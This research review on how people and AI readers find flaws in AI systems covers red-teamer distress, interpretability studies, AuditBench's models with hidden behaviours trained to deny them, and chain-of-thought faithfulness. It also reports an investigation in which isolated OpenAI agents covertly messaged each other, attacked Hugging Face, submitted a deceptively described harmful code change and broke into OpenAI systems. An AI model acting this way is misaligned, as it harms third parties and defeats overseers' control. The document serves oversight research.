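Some red-teamers spend their time provoking insults, threats or descriptions of violence. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affected 20 people in South Korea who had attended universities outside Seoul. Koreans often stereotype such people as less able than graduates of the capital's prestigious universities. The participants had 45 minutes to get chat models to express this prejudice. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous.

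Participants drew on their own experience to think of tests. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in some areas wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and wondered whether a model would reproduce that attitude. Most struggled until their first success, then improved quickly.

On scales from 1 to 10, participants rated the work at 8.4 on average for effort, 7.0 for mental demand and 5.8 for frustration. Their distress rose sharply during the session (an effect size of 1.08). Afterwards they thought less of their group's standing, but their self-esteem as individuals did not change significantly. Five of the 20 participants reacted strongly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

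Participants also described benefits. Many felt they were protecting other people from the same prejudice, which gave them a sense of control. Fourteen said the session was too short and were disappointed to stop.

The study had no comparison group, so some of the distress may have come from doing a difficult, unfamiliar task while researchers watched. But Kim and colleagues had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma-related stress, so a project with less careful screening might do more harm. They measured distress only immediately before and after one session, so their results don't show how long it lasts or what happens to people who do this work every day.

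They also did not test whether distress made participants worse at recognising harmful answers. One participant described accepting the model's insults instead of contesting them. A tester who starts to see such answers as normal might also stop reporting them, but one account is weak evidence for that.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical work on the psychological effects of red-teaming and relied largely on studies of content moderators and other people who repeatedly see traumatic material. Pendse (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argues that red-teamers' mental health is a workplace safety issue. Red-teamers have to imagine harmful behaviour and play along with it to provoke a response, so Pendse also compares them to actors, who have to take on disturbing roles and then leave them behind.

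Much agent testing involves no distressing material. An agent misreading a log, for example, is unlikely to upset the tester. The risk of distress is greater for people who test whether an agent would help a user stalk or threaten someone, because they may have to play the user and then read every step the agent takes to help.

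## Do interpretability tools help people find flaws?

Interpretability tools can help people find flaws, but mainly when people already suspect the right flaw or can test a suspicion by changing something inside the model. In several experiments, people liked or trusted an explanation without finding more flaws. Most of these experiments used models that classify images or predict a number from a table, so the results may not hold for agents.

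### With the tool and without it

A fair test gives the tool to some people and not to others, then counts how many real flaws each group finds. It also has to count false alarms. Suppose readers with a tool flag 80% of flawed runs and 40% of sound ones, while readers without it flag 60% and 20%. The first group finds more flaws, but its sensitivity, $d'$, is no higher:

$$z(0.80)-z(0.40)=1.10=z(0.60)-z(0.20).$$

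The tool has only made its users more suspicious. A team could get the same result by asking people to flag anything slightly odd.

People can rate an explanation highly and still miss the flaw, so their opinions of a tool aren't enough to show whether it helps them find flaws. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026), 18 of 20 participants volunteered that diagrams of a failed run were "extremely helpful" or essential. Vineis and colleagues had people and AI models rate explanations of agents' runs for faithfulness, completeness, language and overall satisfaction. Faithfulness matters because an explanation that misdescribes a run will mislead its readers.

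### Experiments from 2018 to 2023

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, so people can inspect each curve. The other five used SHAP, a program that scores how much each input contributed to a prediction.

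The researchers built six common problems into the data and the questions. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, although a question pointed them to each one and any expression of doubt counted as noticing. Only four of the 11 noticed the problem with the ages. One participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and added that it made sense. Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

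Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them scrambled charts, which showed the least important inputs as the most important. That group was less confident in the model but no more likely to voice a suspicion about it, and rated it just as ready for use. More experienced data scientists were less easily misled. Every participant in both studies had a tool, so the results show that people trusted the tools too much, but not that they would have found more problems without them.

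An explanation can also distract people from a mistake. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone who had the model saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula behind them. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices.

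The other two experiments suggest that the formula gave people too much to take in. In one, participants estimated every price before they learned anything about the model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than people had in the first two experiments. In the other, a note pointed out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Someone reading a transcript could also make their own judgment first. In the invented example from the first section, they would decide what the log at step 3 shows before reading the agent's account of it at step 4.

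Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did include a group without explanations. Their 200 participants judged models that identify dog breeds. Some of the models relied on a spurious cue, a mark or pattern that the researchers had added to the training images of one breed. Participants rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend each model. The researchers warned some of them about possible cues. The table gives the median ratings:

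| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important pixels highlighted | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the flawed model. All three groups with explanations rated it 3, while the group without explanations rated it 4, so the explanations may have raised some doubt. But people who saw the most influential training images also rated the sound model 3. Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores gave the flawed model a median rating below the middle of the scale. Concept scores cover only concepts that somebody has thought to name, so they are better suited to confirming a suspicion than to discovering an unexpected cue.

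In a separate analysis of X-ray models, Adebayo and colleagues found that highlighting methods often marked a hospital tag as important even when the model ignored it, so a user could suspect a sound model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests, more optimistically, that some explanations can reveal unknown cues, and proposes a way to score explanation methods on this. Even if an explanation contains the evidence, a person has to notice it.

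Some tools can suggest flaws that nobody has thought of. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in an image classifier. One trigger made it label photographs containing a fork as cicadas. They used nine tools that generate or assemble images likely to set off a chosen wrong answer. They showed the results to 1,000 people, who tried to pick each trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

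The best tools did better than that, but none got people above 50% on average. People who saw the output of all nine tools did best, though the difference could have been due to chance. No tool worked well when the trigger was the visual style of the whole image. Real searches are harder because testers don't get a list that contains the answer. Casper and colleagues also note that planted triggers may be easier to find than natural flaws. Still, the tools gave people clues to failures that ordinary test images would not have revealed.

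### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly confirm that people's preferences are a poor guide. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats, ranging from a bare answer to a plan followed by its execution. They planted one error, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the solutions.

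The 50 participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but plain step-by-step reasoning helped them more to detect and locate errors. With the preferred formats, they also more often reported errors in correct solutions. They trusted these formats highly and showed little willingness to check them. The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, and a plan or outline may be more useful in a transcript of several hundred steps.

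Research on ordinary debugging has found similar results. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), a language model rewrote the error messages that programmers saw when their Python code failed. Programmers found the new messages clearer but did not reliably fix more bugs or fix them faster.

*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) describes a method that explains a classification by showing similar examples. Non-experts judged whether the classification was right more accurately with this method than with another kind of explanation, but the comparison doesn't show that either was better than no explanation.

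Tools that let people intervene look more promising. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, asked eight machine-learning researchers and engineers to debug CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, words written in a picture made the model misclassify it. In the other, replacing a man with a woman made the model predict a lower-status job. Participants first saw which internal components had contributed most to the mistake. They could then change the activation $a_j$ of any component $j$:

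$$a'_j=a_j(1+m_j),\qquad -1\le m_j\le 1.$$

Setting $m_j=-1$ switches the component off, and $m_j=1$ doubles its activation.

All eight participants began to test their ideas by changing components. Six based their trust mainly on how the model responded, not only on how plausible the explanation seemed. Seven identified the problem with written words, and all eight identified the gender bias. Everyone corrected both mistakes, including people who had not worked out what the failure was or which component caused it. As in the earlier study of people who edited agents' messages, correcting a fault did not prove that someone had understood it.

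The study had no comparison group, and participants always worked first without being able to intervene, so practice may explain part of the change in their behaviour. They also saw the correct label beside each image, which made the failure easy to recognise. Participants warned that switching off a component could have side effects, or could correct the prediction for one image without fixing the model.

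### How a feature gets the wrong name

Many interpretability tools divide a model's internal activity into features, which are patterns of activation that may correspond to concepts. To find out what a feature represents, researchers often read the examples that activate it most and look for a common theme. The tool in the CLIP study also labels components based on the images that activate them most.

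Suppose a feature is active at 1,000 steps in a team's transcripts. The agent hides a failed command in the ten steps where the feature is most active, so a researcher names it "concealment". If the agent is hiding something at only 60 of the 1,000 steps, then the next time the feature is active, there is about a 6% chance that the agent is hiding something, though the top ten examples suggested it was close to 100%.

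A researcher who sees the label "concealment" beside a step may read an ambiguous sentence as further evidence that the agent is hiding something. If they check only the steps where the feature is active, they also won't learn how often the agent hides something when the feature is inactive.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that neuron 221 in BERT, an early language model from Google, appeared to respond to different things in different datasets. Among Quora questions, the sentences that most activated it were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events. In novels, they were about characters taking things out of bags and pockets. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets would have given the neuron a clear but misleading name.

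The researchers then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets had the sentences that most activated a neuron, some had those that most activated a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of neurons), and some had sentences drawn at random. Two people read each set without knowing whether its sentences were random.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both readers saw a pattern | Only one did |
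|---|---|---|---|
| Most activated a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Most activated a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Readers found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons, so a clear pattern is weak evidence that a neuron represents the concept the pattern suggests. Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens partly because the model represents similar sentences in similar ways. The sentences at the far end of almost any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, and which sentences those are depends on the collection of text. One reader reported 0.56 patterns per set, and another reported 1.6.

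Some of the patterns were real. For some neurons, a particular word became steadily more or less common as activation rose, in all four of the text collections the researchers used. BERT is much simpler than a current model, and newer tools choose their features more carefully, but anyone who names a feature from the examples that activate it most strongly can make the same mistake.

### Checking a name before relying on it

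The simplest check is to look at examples that weren't used to choose the name. They should come from several kinds of task and include cases where the feature is weakly active or inactive. In the example above, a random 50 of the 1,000 steps would contain only about three concealments, which would show that the name is wrong.

A researcher should also write down predictions of a feature's activity before looking at it, because a loose name for the feature can be made to fit almost any activation afterwards. A colleague could choose 20 new steps at random, hide the feature's activity, and ask the researcher to predict from the text whether the activity is above or below its usual level at each step. Someone guessing with even odds would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

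The team can use controls to check how easily the procedure produces names. They can put random directions through the same steps and mix in random examples, without telling readers which are which. If readers name the random directions as confidently as the real features, their confidence is weak evidence that the names are right.

Suppressing the feature tests whether it affects behaviour. If it drives concealment, the agent should then hide fewer failures. The team should also suppress a random direction by the same amount, because any large change to a model's activity may disrupt what it does. Even a clear difference between the two doesn't prove the feature's name is right. A feature that responds to error messages could also affect whether the agent hides them, so the team should check what else changes.

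### AuditBench

A person can search for a planted flaw only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI investigator to compare tools. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety. Each behaviour has four models, because they combined two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to admit it.

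The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation and usually had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another AI model decided whether any was right. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool in addition to chat | Hidden behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Three tools in which a second AI model writes many varied inputs | 51.6% to 58.0% |
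| The same three techniques, with the investigator writing the inputs | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results of a standard set of automated tests | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity helped only with some models. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the researchers had taught the behaviour through written descriptions and used the weaker training against admitting it. With the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. For the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points.

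A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into many features, helped the investigator in one case to discover that a model was unusually sceptical about AI regulation. The investigator succeeded in one of 16 attempts without the tool and eight of 16 with it. The features had pointed it towards questions about AI policy. However, three other tools each led to success in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

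Sometimes the tools revealed useful evidence but the investigator didn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. Its features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about code. Other tools distracted the investigator. The change meant to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued. The investigator never used the tool for continuing a piece of text in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

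These success rates aren't evidence of how well the tools would work for people. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and much stronger models have since appeared. A human expert might see at once what the programming features implied, but would struggle to read hundreds of generated replies. People and models may also be misled by different things, so the tools could rank differently for people. The narrow training used to plant the behaviours can also leave traces that are easier to find than a natural flaw.

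Sheshadri and colleagues also describe two exercises from 2025 in which people searched for hidden behaviour in models. In one, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. In the other, teams that could not examine the models' internal workings failed to identify the ones deliberately underperforming. These exercises show that people can sometimes find it, but they involved too few teams to show how much any single tool contributes.

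### The chain of thought as an explanation

Transcript readers use the agent's own chain of thought more than any other explanation. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) asked people how they look for errors in long reasoning. Some said they start with the plan, some with key assumptions, and others with signs of difficulty such as repetition. Participants found long reasoning overwhelming and struggled to follow it when the model corrected itself or changed direction. They relied on outside checks, such as searching the web.

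People may also misjudge which earlier step led to a later one. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) asked participants 50 questions about short pieces of reasoning. For each question, they chose which of four earlier steps, if removed, would change what the model wrote at a later point. They were even shown what the model had written instead. The researchers concluded that people misunderstand how the steps in such texts are connected.

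Researchers can test whether written reasoning affects an answer by changing the reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved correctly and altered one step, for example by changing a 2 to a 7. They deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. For Gemma 2, a small model from Google, the effect depended strongly on the kind of problem:

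| Problems | Solved without interference | Wrong answer after the altered step |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the school problems, the model almost always ignored the altered step and reached the right answer. The researchers altered different problems in different ways, which could explain part of the gap. But when they made the same kinds of numerical change to harder arithmetic problems, the model got 64.5% of them wrong.

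Jia and Mu conclude that the reasoning on easy problems gives no useful information to someone monitoring the model. This conclusion is stronger than their experiment supports, because they didn't test whether the reasoning was accurate, only whether the answer depended on it. A model that ignores a false step may have worked out the answer again from the question, and the original step could still have accurately described how the model reached the answer. All the models were small, and one trained specifically to reason passed on fewer errors.

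Two more experiments suggest that the effect varies. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), researchers cut off a model's reasoning at steps they had expected to be important. On tasks with simple answers, this did not do the damage they had predicted. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into the reasoning of three open models and compared 30,000 of the resulting answers with 15,000 ordinary ones. They concluded that the hints changed the answers but that the models did not acknowledge this.

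A reader can therefore treat a mistaken claim in the reasoning as a possible cause, especially on a task the agent finds difficult. The case is stronger if the agent's next actions follow from the claim. In the invented example, the agent wrote at step 4 that the printing function was at fault, then spent six steps rewriting it. If it had repaired the date function instead, the note at step 4 probably would not have guided it.

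A reader can infer much less from what the reasoning leaves out. A misleading suggestion on a web page may have influenced the agent even if the agent never mentioned it. A tester can check by comparing reruns with and without the suggestion.

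## What do human experts add when AI does most of the reading?

People still decide what to look for, notice when evidence is missing, and check what the AI readers report. The most detailed evidence comes from an investigation in which three people used AI agents to read far more than they could have read themselves. In controlled comparisons, some AI readers found more flaws than individual human reviewers, but these comparisons used computer code and research papers rather than agents' transcripts.

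### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI gave cybersecurity tasks to tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep separate. About 1,200 of them found a way to message one another, and about 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Three outside researchers investigated the agents' behaviour and described their work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

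They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board, with over 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes). A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, which take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if every transcript had only a million tokens, one person would need more than 30 working years to read them all.

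The investigators therefore left most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided free computing that would normally have cost about $400,000, or around $300 per transcript.

Before they began, the investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, what instructions they received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself encouraged the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question.

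To answer these questions, the investigators ran 12 searches over the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol listed the relevant passages, explained what was happening in each and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the others, then wrote a report. The investigators themselves read many messages and excerpts from many transcripts. The AI agents had picked most of these excerpts, but some were random and others came from OpenAI's researchers.

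One search for agents that had considered warning a human about what was going on returned ten passages. Only three to six were real examples, and none of those agents warned anyone. A person can check ten passages quickly, but finding out how many examples the search missed would take much longer, because someone would have to read transcripts in which it found nothing.

The AI agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for three of the 12 searches the investigators didn't have time to read and incorporate much of it.

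### Was anything missing?

The investigators initially worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. On their second visit, they tested whether these were enough by drawing 100 random messages from the board and having an AI agent look for each writer's transcript. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the agent found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

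The investigators could have described those 285 transcripts perfectly and still missed most of the attack. They reported this limitation, and OpenAI invited them back to read nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, which picked out runs from the relevant week that mentioned the message board. With these included, they repeated the test on 100 new messages:

| What the AI agent found | Messages |
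|---|---|
| The exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| The likely writer, but not the action | 6 |
| Neither | 1 |

If agents outside the collection had written 5% of the messages, a sample of 100 would contain at most one of their messages only about 4% of the time. The result supports METR's conclusion that agents in the collection produced over 95% of the activity on the board. The transcripts covered a little over 90% of that activity, because many were missing part of a run.

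This test also depended on an AI reader. When the reader misses a writer, the collection looks less complete than it is, as happened when the first search found three writers instead of six. A false match would make it look more complete than it is. The test doesn't cover agents that communicated only elsewhere, although the investigators found signs that this was a small part of the total.

The investigators checked some of the AI agents' other work without reading transcripts. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the AI agents estimated this from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. The investigators hid about 139,000 of these known times, one by one, and estimated each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the check is weak evidence of accuracy in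 long stretches without any. OpenAI also supplied the correct times for 20 actions, and the estimates for those were within a few minutes.

### What the AI readers got wrong

Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked an agent to look for anything interesting, many of its claims did not hold up, although it found some real conflicts between the agents on the board.

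Errors of judgement were harder to catch. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent submitted a harmful change to someone else's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader then suggested that the first had made the incident sound too serious, because other agents on the board had approved the change. Those agents had no right to approve it, so the second opinion made the account worse.

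This bias matters most for conclusions about motives. The investigation found that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans, but it relied on a reader that tended to interpret their behaviour charitably. The number of messages is more reliable, because counting them takes much less judgement.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The investigators never noticed it lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

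People made mistakes too. The investigators kept seeing the word PHASEONE in messages and first thought it was a stage of one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name. They had been reading messages without enough context, which the more complete set of transcripts helped to provide.

METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' errors. This is an informed opinion, since nobody gave a person the same work. METR also says that without AI, the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

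### How independent was the investigation?

Critics objected that the team was too small and the questions too narrow. The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how training had led to the behaviour, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. It was also limited to 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and continued to break into its own systems after 13 July.

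The investigators also could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. They could read what those agents had done, but could not change a step and run the same model again. Their explanations of why the agents acted as they did are therefore less certain than their account of what happened.

Other critics said nobody should call the investigation independent. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it would decide whether to invite the same people next time. It let the investigators publish only 30 passages of the agents' original reasoning, while their private report contained over 100. They had to paraphrase others, which leaves outsiders with less evidence to check.

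METR took no payment apart from the free computing, and states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the removals disclosed in the report. But METR also acknowledges a conflict, because its investigators did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. This influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

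The objections about scope are strong if someone uses the report to judge OpenAI's agents or safeguards in general. They matter less for establishing what happened on the message board that week. The test with 100 messages is good evidence that OpenAI's final selection of transcripts did not leave out much of that activity.

### People and AI critics on the same code

The investigation cannot show whether people or AI readers find more flaws, because the two groups did not read the same material separately. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison from OpenAI. It compared paid reviewers with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience programming in Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

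For much of the comparison, reviewers added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and recorded them. They were supposed to keep only bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts, which made the test harder for AI. Even so, CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT each caught many more of these bugs than other paid reviewers did.

McAleese and colleagues also used natural bugs that a reviewer had already spotted. These are more realistic, but they leave out every bug the reviewer missed. Raters preferred the AI's critiques of these bugs to human critiques 63% of the time.

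Some reviewers started from a critique drafted by CriticGPT. These human-AI teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that did not exist. The reviewers contributed mainly by removing false alarms. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added new ones.

McAleese and colleagues think some people could have outperformed the models. The reviewers wrote fewer comments than the AI and sometimes didn't know the software library the code used. The models are also several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to how people compare with AI now.

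### Reviewing research papers

A more recent comparison looks at reviews of machine-learning research. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, compared human reviews of 600 conference papers with reviews by five AI systems. Nobody knows every flaw in a paper, so they pooled all the flaws that any person or AI system had reported. An AI judge removed duplicates, checked each flaw against the paper and classed it as critical or minor. The table shows the average share of the pool that each reviewer found:

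| Reviewer | Critical flaws | Minor flaws |
|---|---|---|
| People | 31.1% | 25.3% |
| Reviewer2 | 64.4% | 47.0% |
| DeepReview | 34.9% | 23.1% |
| TreeReview | 24.5% | 31.6% |
| CycleReviewer | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| SEA | 19.7% | 20.8% |

The best of the five AI systems found twice as many critical flaws as people did, but three found fewer than people. A specialised system may not be necessary, since the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found 68.5% of the critical flaws in 60 of the papers with a single instruction to review each one.

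Phan and colleagues say their human figure is for individual reviewers, but papers at these conferences normally have several. If three reviewers each found 31% of the critical flaws independently, together they would find about 67%, roughly as many as the best AI system. Real reviewers may find more of the same flaws than this assumes, although 84% of the flaws that people contributed to the pool were each reported by only one person.

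As in the usability studies, each share also depends on what everyone else found, so flaws that only an AI system reported lower the people's share. That is fair if those flaws are real and matter. Twenty experienced researchers checked a sample and agreed with the AI judge 77% of the time about whether a flaw was valid. They agreed much less about which flaws were critical, with a weighted kappa of 0.35. Reviewer2's first place among the AI systems is more secure, because it also came first with two other AI judges.

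Human reviews did reflect the quality of the whole paper better than AI reviews. Human reviewers identified a larger share of the pooled critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, while the AI systems showed no significant difference. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because the conferences used those same human reviews to decide which papers to accept.

### A blinded test with planted flaws

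Researchers don't need a pool if they plant the flaws themselves. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare. They made three copies of each and planted one flaw in every copy. For example, a flawed model might underestimate the risk for one group of patients, or treat a known risk factor as protective. GPT-6 Astra then examined all 32 models three times each without being told which ones had planted flaws. It could send a model descriptions of invented patients and see the predictions, but couldn't look inside the model.

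GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts, three for each of 24 flawed models. All three failures were on the same model, so asking the same AI reader again never helped.

The reports also listed many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of all the reported problems, and 60% of those failed a test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failures involved something that was in the model but too small to pass. About 15% of the 1,089 involved something the researchers couldn't find in the model at all.

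A person who read only the first problem on each list would have done well with the flawed models, because the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful attempts. But GPT-6 Astra also reported problems in 21 of the 24 examinations of models with no planted flaw. The first problem passed the check in only six of those 21, and in 11 the researchers could not find it in the model.

The results don't show how people compare with AI, because no human auditors took part. The instructions named the three kinds of flaw to look for, and a program written to search for them found all 24 planted flaws. Deciding which kinds of flaw to look for may therefore be harder than finding the flaws. Auditing a prediction model is also simpler than reading an agent's transcript, because the auditor can run any number of new tests and the model always gives the same answer to the same input.

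### Finding the decisive step

AI readers do much worse when they have to identify the exact step that caused an agent to fail. This work is worth automating because it takes people so long. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) report that human annotators spent an average of 20 to 24 minutes on each of 170 failed runs, or 62.5 hours in all.

Their automatic method, AgentRx, turns the task's rules and the descriptions of the agent's tools into checks. One check might compare the number of products an agent reports with the number its tool returned. The method records every violation with the evidence for it, and an AI judge uses this record to choose the step. Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx located the right step 75% more often, in relative terms, than earlier methods did.

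The improvement did not carry over to a broader test. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic methods on seven sets of failed runs. AgentRx averaged 23.1%, and seven models given only the transcript and an instruction averaged between 20% and 31%. The paper's own method, TrajDebug, averaged 34.1%. It has to quote the agent's mistaken claim and the evidence against it, then checks whether the agent later corrected the mistake. On two of the seven sets, at least one model given only the transcript and an instruction did better than TrajDebug.

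Accuracy was lower on the longest runs. The table shows four of the sets:

| Type of task | Average steps | TrajDebug | Best model with a simple instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions for automatically generated teams of agents | 9 | 48.4% | 46.8% |
| Customer service | 29 | 52.8% | 52.5% |
| Simulated household tasks | 60 | 26.0% | 19.0% |
| Large coding tasks | 120 | 24.4% | 17.4% |

Long runs contain more errors that look like they could be decisive. Qi and colleagues examined 50 failed runs by hand and found an average of 7.6 errors per run. The agents later repaired 62% of the errors that were not decisive.

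For the customer service and coding runs, the correct answer was the step that at least two of three human annotators had chosen. Agreement among the annotators, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.91 for customer service and 0.67 for coding. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which can only lower the figure, so pairs of annotators must have chosen the same step in at least 67% of the coding runs on average. TrajDebug matched the majority choice in 24% of those runs.

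That gap does not necessarily mean people are better at finding the true cause, because the annotators may have shared a mistaken idea of it. Experts also agreed much less when In and colleagues let them flag several steps without guidance. Teams define the decisive step differently, too. Barke and colleagues look for the first error from which the agent never recovers. In one run from Zhang and colleagues' collection, they found that the agents had recovered from the error in the original label and failed only after a later one. A method that chose the later step would be right by Barke and colleagues' definition but wrong by the one behind the original label.

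An AI reader may still be useful when it misidentifies the step where an agent went wrong. Qi and colleagues turned TrajDebug's diagnoses into advice and had an agent retry the tasks it had failed. The average success rate across three sets of tasks rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. Advice from a model given simple instructions raised it to 87.3%, although such models are generally worse at finding the exact step. Some of the improvement may have come from the second attempt itself, because the study didn't test the agent retrying without advice.

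### Which tasks still rest on people?

People no longer have a clear advantage over AI at provoking some kinds of failure. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated red-teamer found more successful attacks than human red-teamers on a test of prompt injection, in which attackers use hostile text to try to divert a model from its task.

The strongest case for human readers is their judgment of what an agent's behaviour means. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack saw that approval from other misbehaving agents did not excuse an agent's behaviour, while two AI readers did not make this clear. People are also still better at agreeing on the decisive step of a long run, but the tests measure this against human labels, so an AI reader that found a better explanation than the annotators would lose points.

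People also have to ask whether they have the right evidence. The investigators designed the test that exposed the missing transcripts, questioned nine OpenAI researchers about the data and requested more of it. This is only one case, and an AI agent did the tracing. A future AI investigator might propose such a test itself. AuditBench gives some reason for caution, because its AI investigator, a small model, sometimes had useful evidence and did not follow it up.

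People will likely be needed less and less to check individual claims. In the 2024 study, people removed false alarms from the AI's critiques. Two years later, Liu and Yang could leave most of that work to a program, because the program could test each claim directly on the prediction model. It can be just as easy to test whether an agent misread a number, but it is usually harder to test whether the agent meant to deceive someone.

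The studies don't show how fast the remaining advantages will disappear, because they used different tasks. The figures for finding the decisive step could soon be out of date, since the models in that comparison were already behind the best ones by the end of 2026. METR's team also got somewhat better results within a few weeks by changing its instructions to the AI readers.

Even if the AI models doing the reading became more capable, someone would still need to check whether they are honest. A stronger model may make fewer mistakes, but it could also be better at hiding deliberate ones, and people will be able to read a shrinking share of what it reads.

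## How should a flaw-finding exercise be organised?

Experts should search separately at first, each with a written goal and a fixed period. The team should reserve about a quarter of its hours for trying to prove its own findings wrong. No published study seems to have tested a complete plan like this on AI agents. Experiments on language models support a few parts of it, experiments in other fields support others, and the rest only seem reasonable.

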